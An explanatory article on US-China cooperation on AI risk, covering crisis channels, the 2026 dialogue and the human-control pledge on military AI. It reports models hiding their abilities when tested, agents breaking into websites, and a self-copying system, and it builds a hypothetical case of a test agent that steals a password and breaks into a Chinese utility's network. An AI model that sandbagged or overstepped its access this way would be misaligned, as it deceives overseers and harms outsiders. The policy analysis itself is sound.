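# Great-power cooperation on AI risk: security channels, safety research and standards

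## What rivals can cooperate on, and why the scope is disputed

Great-power cooperation on AI risk is what rival states do, together or in parallel, to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence while still competing to lead in it. Those states are now chiefly the United States and China. On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later, after a summit in Shenzhen, the result he announced was a verbal understanding that humans should take part in any major military decision (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That understanding addresses only one danger, while testing methods are relevant to almost every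 danger a model may pose. The dispute over scope is about how much of AI risk rivals can usefully handle together.

### The risks, and which of them cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer, so a single release can create several dangers.

One risk is an accident, in which a model does something its developers did not intend. The severe case is loss of control, when people can no longer reliably correct an AI system or shut it down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes early warning signs of loss of control. Some models can distinguish tests from real use and may understate their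 abilities. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, which leaves human staff less able to check the overseers.

Misuse requires a person with bad intentions, such as an extortionist or a terrorist seeking a pathogen. Casper and colleagues report that models outperform PhD-level experts on some misuse-relevant benchmarks of biochemical skill, and that users can consistently bypass the safeguards. They also report that new models abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities known in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent. These findings do not measure how many attacks occur. A high benchmark score does not show that a novice could make a weapon, and defenders can fix the flaws AI finds before anyone exploits them.

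Military escalation is the danger that military AI starts a war or makes one worse, for instance by giving a false warning or leaving commanders less time to decide. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Liao concedes that nobody has yet worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error would trigger a war.

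Scientists classify AI risks differently from diplomats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market, and none of its headings mentions military use. The two groups may therefore have different risks in mind when they discuss "AI risk".

Misuse crosses borders most easily. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. Casper and colleagues point out that the model's risks then spread "internationally and irreversibly", since users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. They estimate that such open models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Even when the weights stay private, a criminal in one country can use a model from another to attack a victim in a third.

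Loss of control could cross borders through computer networks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions a hypothetical system that copies and improves itself without human approval. Border controls would do little to contain such a system. Escalation crosses borders by definition, though it mainly concerns the states that might fight. Many other harms are domestic, such as a hospital's AI tool giving wrong advice, and the country's own regulators can deal with them.

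The help a government needs from abroad depends partly on how an AI danger arises. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes police cooperation against cross-border misuse, modeled on the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. For loss of control over AI, it proposes multilateral dialogue, with the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions as precedents. The police of rival governments need little mutual trust to pursue criminals who threaten both. Loss of control, however, would probably begin inside a laboratory, so working on it with a rival means discussing what happens there.

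### The forms of cooperation

A security channel is official contact meant to prevent war or escalation, such as a hotline, a military pledge or arms control talks. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that US and Chinese defence officials used two such channels in November 2026, a working group on crisis communications in Washington and another on unsafe encounters between the two militaries in Shanghai. Arms control is more demanding because it requires rivals to agree limits on weapons or their use, usually with some means of checking compliance.

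Safety research is technical work to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour and prevent it. A standard is a published, agreed specification of how to build, test or manage something. Bucknall and colleagues point to the cryptographic standards of the International Organization for Standardization, which let countries share a specification while each keeps its own secure implementation. Experts from rival countries can also hold unofficial talks, often with officials informed. These are called Track II dialogues, to distinguish them from official diplomacy, which is Track I.

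Any of these may involve a lot of joint work or almost none. Bucknall and colleagues use "cooperation" to cover both coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals and pursue them separately, and collaboration, in which they pursue a shared goal jointly.

Bucknall and colleagues give the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement as an example of coordination. Ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to steer AI towards good uses, without any joint effort to act on it. As an example of collaboration, the paper cites the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, which in 2024 jointly tested o1, a model from the US company OpenAI, before its release. Scholars disagree about what the two terms mean, as the paper acknowledges, but the distinction is useful when reading communiqués, where "cooperation"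 can mean either. Both measures Bessent mentioned in November look like coordination, since two governments can endorse a principle on military decisions, or tell each other how they test models, without then working together.

Some undertakings also ask far more of a government than others. The table runs from the least demanding to the most.

| Step | What each side takes on | Example |
|---|---|---|
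| Warning each other | Telling the other side about a serious incident | The incident channel that the US and China agreed in September 2026 |
| Stating shared principles | Endorsing a common view in public | The Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| Exchanging methods | Explaining how it does something | The practices for testing models that Bessent expected to exchange |
| Working jointly | Putting staff, models or equipment into one task | The US and UK institutes' test of o1 |
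| Adopting common standards | Building or testing to an agreed specification from then on | International cryptographic standards |
| Accepting binding limits | Giving up an option, usually under some form of checking | The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped the yield of US and Soviet underground nuclear tests |

This order reflects how much each form of cooperation commits rivals, but other difficulties do not always increase with commitment. Bucknall and colleagues, who compare four areas of research, judge shared protocols easier for rivals than joint evaluations, even though a standard binds its users for longer than a single test does. Rivals reveal little by writing down what both already know, but they may reveal a lot by letting each other's staff examine their models.

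States also do not have to take the steps in order. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a sequence in which the United States and China begin by exchanging information, countries then move to declarations and shared research infrastructure, and a formal agreement comes last, using verification methods the two powers have already tried with each other. The Cold War offers some support for this idea. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet specialists worked together on ways to measure nuclear tests, and Bucknall and colleagues credit the exercise with helping to advance arms control. But exchanging methods can be worthwhile even if it leads to no further cooperation.

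### Wide and deep

A proposal to "widen" cooperation may add subjects or ask for more commitment on a subject already agreed. An exchange of test methods can cover anything from cyberattacks to loss of control, but it leaves each side free to ignore what it hears. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty bound both governments, but only on one kind of nuclear test.

The Shenzhen understanding is narrow and, so far, shallow. VOA reported that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major. Cooperation that is both wide and deep, such as a treaty covering all superintelligence development, remains a proposal.

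Measures of international cooperation can blur the distinction between working with rivals and working with allies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries on their international engagement. Its top tier for participation goes to countries active in all of the following: international mechanisms, standards, statements, evaluations and conferences. This mostly measures how widely a country participates. Further criteria cover agreements to share information on AI risks, joint safety notices and multinational exercises with AI scenarios. A country could meet these criteria by working only with its allies, so a good grade is weak evidence that it cooperates with a rival.

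The dispute over scope comes largely from disagreement about which risk matters most. In June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. Anyone who shares that view will prefer to cooperate on subjects that don't affect the race. Human involvement in military decisions seems to qualify, and Bessent defended it in November as having nothing to do with competition. Testing is harder to separate from the race, because a developer who knows how to measure what a model can do also knows something about how to improve it. Bessent also treated misuse as a reason to stay ahead. He spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and, The Straits Times reported, named US laboratories' technological lead as the best defence. Others would see a danger that crosses borders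 as a reason for joint work.

The case for a wider agenda can also rest on self-interest. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported former officials' view that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument is attractive because it requires no goodwill on either side, but Chinese officials would also learn about the United States from the same talks.

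Casper and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what is learned often benefits every party "at little to no competitive cost". Bucknall and colleagues think the competitive disadvantage depends on the area, because some safety techniques also make models more powerful and some tests draw on weapons secrets. Their position is more convincing because it lets a government refuse to cooperate on one subject and still cooperate on others.

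Beijing describes the agenda in broader terms than Bessent did. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In its readout of the summit, China promised greater cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. These general statements don't commit either country to a particular task. The venue for agreeing on specific tasks is the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which the two governments agreed to in September, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

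### Why the United States and China, and why the Cold War

The United States and China are the main pair because they are the two leading AI powers, and an agreement that excluded either one would leave out much of frontier AI development. Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers in the two countries collaborate more than those in any other two countries, while official cooperation on AI has been far more limited.

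Writers usually cite the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent, because they worked together to reduce some dangers even while preparing for war with each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race to artificial general intelligence, cites Bucknall and colleagues in presenting the Cold War as an example of substantial cooperation between rivals.

Bucknall and colleagues give several reasons why rivals cooperate, drawing on cases from the Cold War and since. Some risks are too large for any state to handle alone, such as money laundering through cryptocurrency, which the United States and China have agreed to act against jointly. A technological leader may also benefit from sharing technology with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent the use of a nuclear weapon without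 an authorised code. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

Rivals may also want to make each other's behaviour more predictable. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft first. The United States and Russia have both left the treaty. Rivals also cooperate to share costs, as with the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project, although ITER is nine years behind schedule.

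These cases show that rivals can cooperate on dangerous technology, but not how often they try and fail, because Bucknall and colleagues took their examples from writing on AI safety cooperation, which is more likely to mention successes than abandoned talks.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also limited because private firms lead the development of AI, whereas governments owned the weapons. Washington could share the design of a nuclear weapon lock because it owned the design. Companies have written most of the rules for identifying and limiting severe AI risks, and only companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. A government that promises to exchange testing methods with a rival is therefore promising knowledge held largely by companies.

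Software is also easy to copy. A model is a set of files, and anyone who holds the weights can duplicate them. Building a warhead, by contrast, requires fissile material and a factory, and inspectors can count warheads. A limit on models is therefore harder to check than a limit on missiles, and no government can recall a model once its weights are public. Easy copying also makes some kinds of help easier to give, since one side can share a safety technique or a set of test questions and still keep its own copy.

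## Crisis channels and pledges on military AI

A crisis channel lets a government explain an alarming event to a rival before the rival acts on a guess. The two sides can use it even if they agree on nothing else. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create such a channel for AI. They can draw on two Cold War models: the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

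### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders could take hours to arrive, because embassy staff had to encode, send, decode and translate them. The two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link in June 1963. The original hotline was a teleprinter circuit that ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit in reserve. It had no telephone, although Berkowitz reports that some people have likened the new AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

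The American terminal was in the Pentagon. Operators at both ends worked around the clock and exchanged test messages every hour to confirm that the line worked and was staffed. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and the receiving side translated. Written messages avoided the risk that leaders talking through interpreters would mishear each other, and they gave advisers time to consider a reply. The link was for the heads of government, so a message on it carried their authority. But the memorandum did not list events that they had to report, and either leader could stay silent.

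The leaders first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that US aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, and without the message their crews might have taken the launch of carrier aircraft for the start of an American intervention. Kosygin had good reason to believe Johnson, because those crews could watch whether the aircraft did what he had said.

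Leaders could still mislead each other about matters that were harder to check or already decided. When Jimmy Carter used the hotline in December 1979 to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Carter publicly called the reply false. He could infer from it that Moscow meant to defend its actions, but the exchange did not reverse the invasion.

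In the 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if these could create such a risk. An officer who read the agreement could tell fairly quickly whether an event had to be reported.

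The Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with smaller events, and navies ran it. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and pointed weapons at each other. In May 1967 the US destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A captain who saw a missile launcher swing towards his ship had very little time to judge whether it was harassment or an attack.

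The agreement reduced that doubt by banning some of the acts that caused it. Crews could no longer simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Ships watching the other fleet had to keep out of its way and used agreed signals to show what they were about to do. Each navy broadcast a warning, normally three to five days ahead, of any exercise that would endanger ships or aircraft. After a collision, the navies exchanged information through the officers posted to each other's capitals as attachés. Delegations also met every year to review complaints.

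Once both navies had promised not to aim weapons at each other, a captain who saw the other side do so could infer that its crew was either breaking the rules on purpose or preparing to fire. Routine harassment became a less likely explanation. The agreement lasted partly because each navy could see breaches for itself and respond in kind. It also helped that naval officers, who had a personal interest in avoiding collisions, handled the complaints mostly out of public view.

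Neither arrangement addressed the underlying rivalry. The Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for more than two decades after the hotline opened. The naval agreement did not cover submerged submarines or limit how many warships either side deployed or where they sailed. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the Americans' right to pass through Soviet territorial waters, a dispute that rules for avoiding accidents could not settle.

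Washington and Beijing already have telephone links for crises, but getting someone to answer has been difficult. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. Beijing said that Washington had not created a proper atmosphere for talking. A government that takes this view will withhold contact during disputes, when a crisis channel is most needed.

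### Official talks on AI, 2023 to September 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The only round under Biden took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the delegations were poorly matched. The United States sent technology specialists, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, a specialist in relations with the United States who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.

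The public accounts of the meeting also differed. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

It is unclear how far the Geneva talks concerned military AI. Before the talks, US officials had complained that China was deploying AI across its civilian and military sectors in ways that harmed American security. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reported that on 2 May the State Department official Paul Dean had also invited China and Russia to declare that AI would never decide on the use of nuclear weapons. But in their short public accounts of the talks, both governments referred to AI risks in general, and neither recorded an exchange about nuclear weapons.

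The pledge that Dean wanted began as American policy in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, according to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, which includes the recollections of former National Security Council official Pranay Vaddi. The review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year, and US officials then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China.

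When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting, so each can hold the other to a published text.

But the joint statement is narrower than the American policy. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information used to make it. A military could comply and still let AI systems detect an apparent attack, rank the targets and recommend a response. A leader with a few minutes to decide might have little other information. Compliance is also almost impossible to verify, because foreign observers cannot tell whether an officer has weighed a machine's advice or simply approved it.

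Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. They chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but it is less clear what, if anything, they settled on AI. In its account of the September summit, China referred to continuing a dialogue on AI, and the White House referred to the "next" exchange. Both phrases suggest that some talks had taken place before the two governments gave them a formal name.

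Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. According to War on the Rocks, US officials there proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. Bessent said the aim was more transparency between the two leading AI powers.

Trump and Xi then approved a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times. The fact sheet set November 2026 as the deadline for the next exchange. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese foreign ministry announced both measures with "AI" in place of "SI", as reported in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

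A larger difference is that Beijing's account of the leaders' meeting added two points: the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, and AI must stay under human control. Neither point appears in the American sentences on AI that War on the Rocks compares with it. Beijing also announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) noted that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. The American text therefore commits Washington to talks and a line of communication, while the Chinese text also contains general principles that Beijing can cite later.

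War on the Rocks classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They are not arms control, because they do not limit either side's AI development and include no means of enforcement or verification. This fits how Trump presented the deal. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that he told reporters the United States was leading by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up". His reluctance is compatible with a warning line, but it probably limits how much technical detail American officials will send over it.

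On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel. It would be a direct line for either to promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC what they had agreed about military AI. The Straits Times quoted him as saying first that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

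Armies use AI for many small decisions, such as picking out objects in drone footage, and a rule on "any military decisions" would require a person in every one of them. A rule on launching major operations would require a person only at the start, so a commander could approve an offensive and then leave software to choose the targets. The US government has not said whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report whose title means "An algorithm must not decide on life and death".

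The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. On AI, Xi spoke only of guarding against safety risks and keeping the technology under human control, according to the Xinhua report in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This is close to what Beijing had published in September. It is also compatible with Bessent's version, because human control over all AI would include military AI. But Xinhua reported it as Xi's general view, not as the specific agreement between the two presidents that Bessent described.

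VOA noted that the agreement does not appear in any written statement, so anyone trying to hold Beijing to it could cite only an American minister's television interview. The understanding is broader than the 2024 statement, since it covers conventional operations as well as nuclear weapons, but it is a weaker commitment because in 2024 both governments endorsed the same point.

The leaders could agree on a written text that day when they wanted one. After the bilateral meeting, Trump and Xi joined Vladimir Putin for the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers, and they issued a joint declaration. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, found that the three governments published similar versions, which differed mainly in the order of the names. The full text in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*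 (2026) has four points, which cover United Nations reform, refined petroleum supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war, and do not mention AI.

The three leaders repeated a sentence from the US-Soviet statement of November 1985, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not repeat the 2024 commitment to human control. The dialogue could cover AI in nuclear command systems, but the declaration does not require it to. Chinese experts are already cautious about three-way nuclear talks. Global Times (2026) cited one who considered them neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal remains far smaller than those of the other two countries.

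Whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue met its November deadline depends on what counts as an exchange. The Korea Times took the exchange mentioned in the White House fact sheet to be the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, where AI came up. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of officials or the opening of the incident channel.

The two militaries were in more regular contact through their November working groups on crisis communications and unsafe encounters. But The Korea Times reported in early December that progress was slow on the military memorandum promised in September because officials in the US administration disagreed about it.

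Relations had also cooled since the summit. Washington tightened its chip rules on 16 November, and on 30 November it warned American companies of growing risks in China. Beijing called the warning "malicious smearing". WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reported that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### An accidental intrusion, followed through the channel

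Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, can find security flaws. Because of a mistake in the set-up, the agent can reach the open internet. Without being told to, it obtains a password, enters the network of a Chinese electricity company and copies some files that seem useful for its task.

In 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, The Straits Times reported. The researcher Christopher LaRoche discussed such cases in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November. He wrote that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. He called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction".

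Either company might notice the intrusion first. If the American company does, the US government may still not find out, because no federal law obliges AI developers to report security incidents to it, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian commentary on how the two powers might tame AI. Some states have passed such laws, but federal bills have stalled. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September requires them to find and fix safety problems but sets no duty or deadline for informing regulators. A company might delay telling the government because it fears lawsuits or does not yet know what its agent did.

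Washington's explanation would be more credible if it reported the intrusion before the Chinese found it, because a government engaged in spying would rarely reveal an intrusion its target had not noticed. The same explanation would look like an excuse if it came the day after they found it.

**Attribution.** Chinese investigators would probably see traffic from rented servers in the United States and an intruder that worked very fast. An American intelligence agency could leave the same traces. Before calling the intrusion an accident, officials in Washington would have to establish that none of their own agencies was involved and that no criminal had hijacked the agent.

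The best evidence would be the company's logs, which record the agent's instructions and actions, and officials might need the company's help to interpret them. Delo puts the annual budget of the main US body for testing AI at only 15 million dollars, against almost 90 million for its British counterpart. China has a similar gap between expertise and authority. Several agencies are responsible for AI, and many of the best technical experts work in institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs.

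How long investigators have depends on what the agent did. If it copied files at an electricity company, they might have days. But if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government could have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to the American and Chinese experts quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). In that case, an official message that waited for a full investigation would arrive too late.

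**The decision to notify.** An American official who has the company's report must now decide whether the event is an "incident". The agent acted without authorisation, but it entered a company's network rather than a government's and did no visible damage. Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents without saying what makes one serious. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Different departments in Washington would normally handle these, and each might assume that another was responsible for the report.

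The lack of a definition also makes silence hard to interpret. If both governments had promised to report every intrusion by an AI agent, silence would suggest that the intrusion was deliberate or that the other government did not know about it. Without such a promise, silence might equally mean that an official considered the event too minor to report. The US-Soviet agreement of 1971 had less of this problem, because a possible nuclear detonation is a much clearer trigger than an "AI incident".

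It is even harder to get governments to report near misses. According to Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً*, an Arabic summary of an analysis in The National Interest, an AI-assisted intelligence report in September wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to intercept it before senior officials discovered the mistake. This account needs firmer confirmation. If it is accurate, reporting the episode would have meant admitting an intelligence failure that the Chinese might never have noticed. Few governments would do that without a prior agreement.

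One solution is to define incidents by their target. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reported that the experts in the US-China dialogue proposed putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over consequential cyberattacks, and creating a hotline for incidents with autonomous AI. Any AI intrusion into a nuclear system would then call for an immediate message. An intrusion at the electricity company would not be covered unless the governments added critical infrastructure to the list.

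Wu also asked who would staff each end of the line, and the answer is not in the published texts. Bessent and He Lifeng prepared the September agreement, but both are mainly economic officials, and neither runs his country's cyber defences. If the message went to He's staff, they would have to pass it to the agencies investigating the break-in and, in a serious case, to the armed forces. If it went through the military's crisis line, the civilian investigators might not see it. The Chinese side might also decline to answer, as it did in 2023. The Cold War hotline avoided much of this uncertainty by having fixed terminals, permanent staff and hourly tests.

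A statement that the intrusion was an accident would do little by itself to convince the Chinese, since a government caught spying would say the same. Washington could make the statement more convincing by giving the time of entry, the internet addresses the agent used, the password it obtained and a list of the files it copied. The Chinese could then check these details against their own records.

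If an intelligence agency were behind the intrusion, sending such a message would also mean losing access it had worked to gain, because the Chinese could use the password and addresses to shut the intruder out. A suspicious reader in Beijing could still object that the Americans had given up a minor operation to protect a larger one. The details would show what the agent did but leave doubt about who had wanted it done.

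American officials would also have doubts about sending these notifications, because the details could reveal how the agent got in and therefore how capable it was. A vague message would protect that information but give Beijing less reason to believe the message. The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a short list of facts that every notification must contain, enough to identify the intrusion without describing the model.

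The first message sent over a crisis channel would be the hardest to believe, because there would be no earlier ones to compare it with. American and Soviet naval officers met annually, which let each side learn how honestly the other handled complaints about minor incidents. Washington and Beijing could build a similar record before a serious case arises by reporting small AI incidents or rehearsing with invented ones.

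## How the description of AI risk shapes the agenda

Before governments can talk about an AI risk, officials have to decide what kind of problem it is. This framing influences which ministry takes charge, how much it keeps secret, whom it invites and what it counts as success. If officials see a model mainly as a weapon, the defence ministry will probably lead and say little about what the model can do. Officials who see it as a machine that may fail are more likely to send engineers to compare tests.

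Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that finds unknown flaws in software, became an export control issue as well as a software security issue within about two months. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts that Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release the model publicly. It set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations protect their systems, and the project now has 150 members in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. In June the US government used its export control powers to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to a version with extra safeguards.

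Governments also send different kinds of officials to the same meeting. When China and Britain held their first official talks on AI in May 2025, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department led China's delegation, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The British foreign ministry sent its director for international science and technology. China also brought officials responsible for science, industry and the internet, and we can't tell from job titles what the two sides said. But a science director is more likely to look for subjects the two sides could study than an arms control official, who is used to negotiating what the other side will give up.

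### When a risk becomes a security threat

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed a theory of what happens when leaders describe something as a security threat, a process they called securitisation. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) summarises the theory as treating security as a status that people give to an issue, not an objective condition. A leader presents the issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as the state, and argues that it justifies exceptional measures. If the audience agrees, the leader can keep information secret or bypass ordinary debate in ways that people would otherwise resist.

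The theory allows that the threat is real. Road accidents kill more people than terrorism in most countries, but governments mostly leave road safety to transport ministries. The security label changes how a government handles a danger. It brings money and attention but reduces the number of people who may discuss the issue. A scientist who used to compare model tests with Chinese colleagues at conferences may need permission to do so once her government classifies the results.

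Chinese experts disagree about whether this trade is worth making for AI. In 2025 AI Safety in China reported on a scholar at Tongji University who wanted China to treat existential risks from AI as a national security issue. This would probably make them a higher priority for the government. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, also from AI Safety in China, cites another Chinese expert who warned against "securitizing civilian AI" and wanted talks limited in scope, with equal obligations.

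Both effects were visible in 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes a US executive order and a presidential memorandum, both issued in June, that put AI safety within a national security framework. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees them as a sign that the two governments increasingly agree that AI safety is important. But she reports that distrust has spread into AI security. US officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. China's national vulnerability database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

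### Four descriptions of the danger

Most proposals for cooperation rely on one of four descriptions of AI risk. The table shows who would probably handle the risk under each description, though governments often mix them.

| AI risk as | Who would probably lead | What they would keep secret | What they would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strategic weapon | Defence ministries and intelligence agencies | Most of what their models can do | No war, and no decisive lead for the rival |
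| A shared accident hazard | Technology ministries and testing institutes | The inner workings of models, but fewer of the tests | Fewer dangerous failures |
| A tool for non-state attackers | Police, cyber defence and health agencies | How they detect attackers | Attacks prevented |
| A global public good | Foreign and development ministries, UN bodies | Relatively little | Wide access to safety tools, or to AI itself |

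**A strategic weapon.** In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Foreign Affairs, October 2023), Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison compared AI with nuclear weapons. They knew the comparison was imperfect, but thought the United States and China should discuss limits before a catastrophe forced them to. They proposed that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first talk privately about how each saw the risks and what he was doing about them. A group of American and Chinese scientists would then advise the two leaders, so the scientists' work would depend on the leaders opening talks first.

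*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) developed the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons into a theory of deterrence. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that built it first might gain a permanent advantage, so a rival that expected this would have a strong reason to sabotage the project. The rival could start with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bomb data centres. If both countries expect sabotage, in theory neither will try to build superintelligence alone. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

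The best argument for MAIM is that states would have a motive for sabotage even without a theory describing it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Governments would therefore do better to plan for that reaction and add measures to keep the situation stable.

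But nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a country to act before its rival's project succeeds, so the country has to know how close the project is. The main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is that rivals cannot reliably observe each other's progress. A government could bomb a harmless data centre or miss a dangerous advance that needed no new buildings. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

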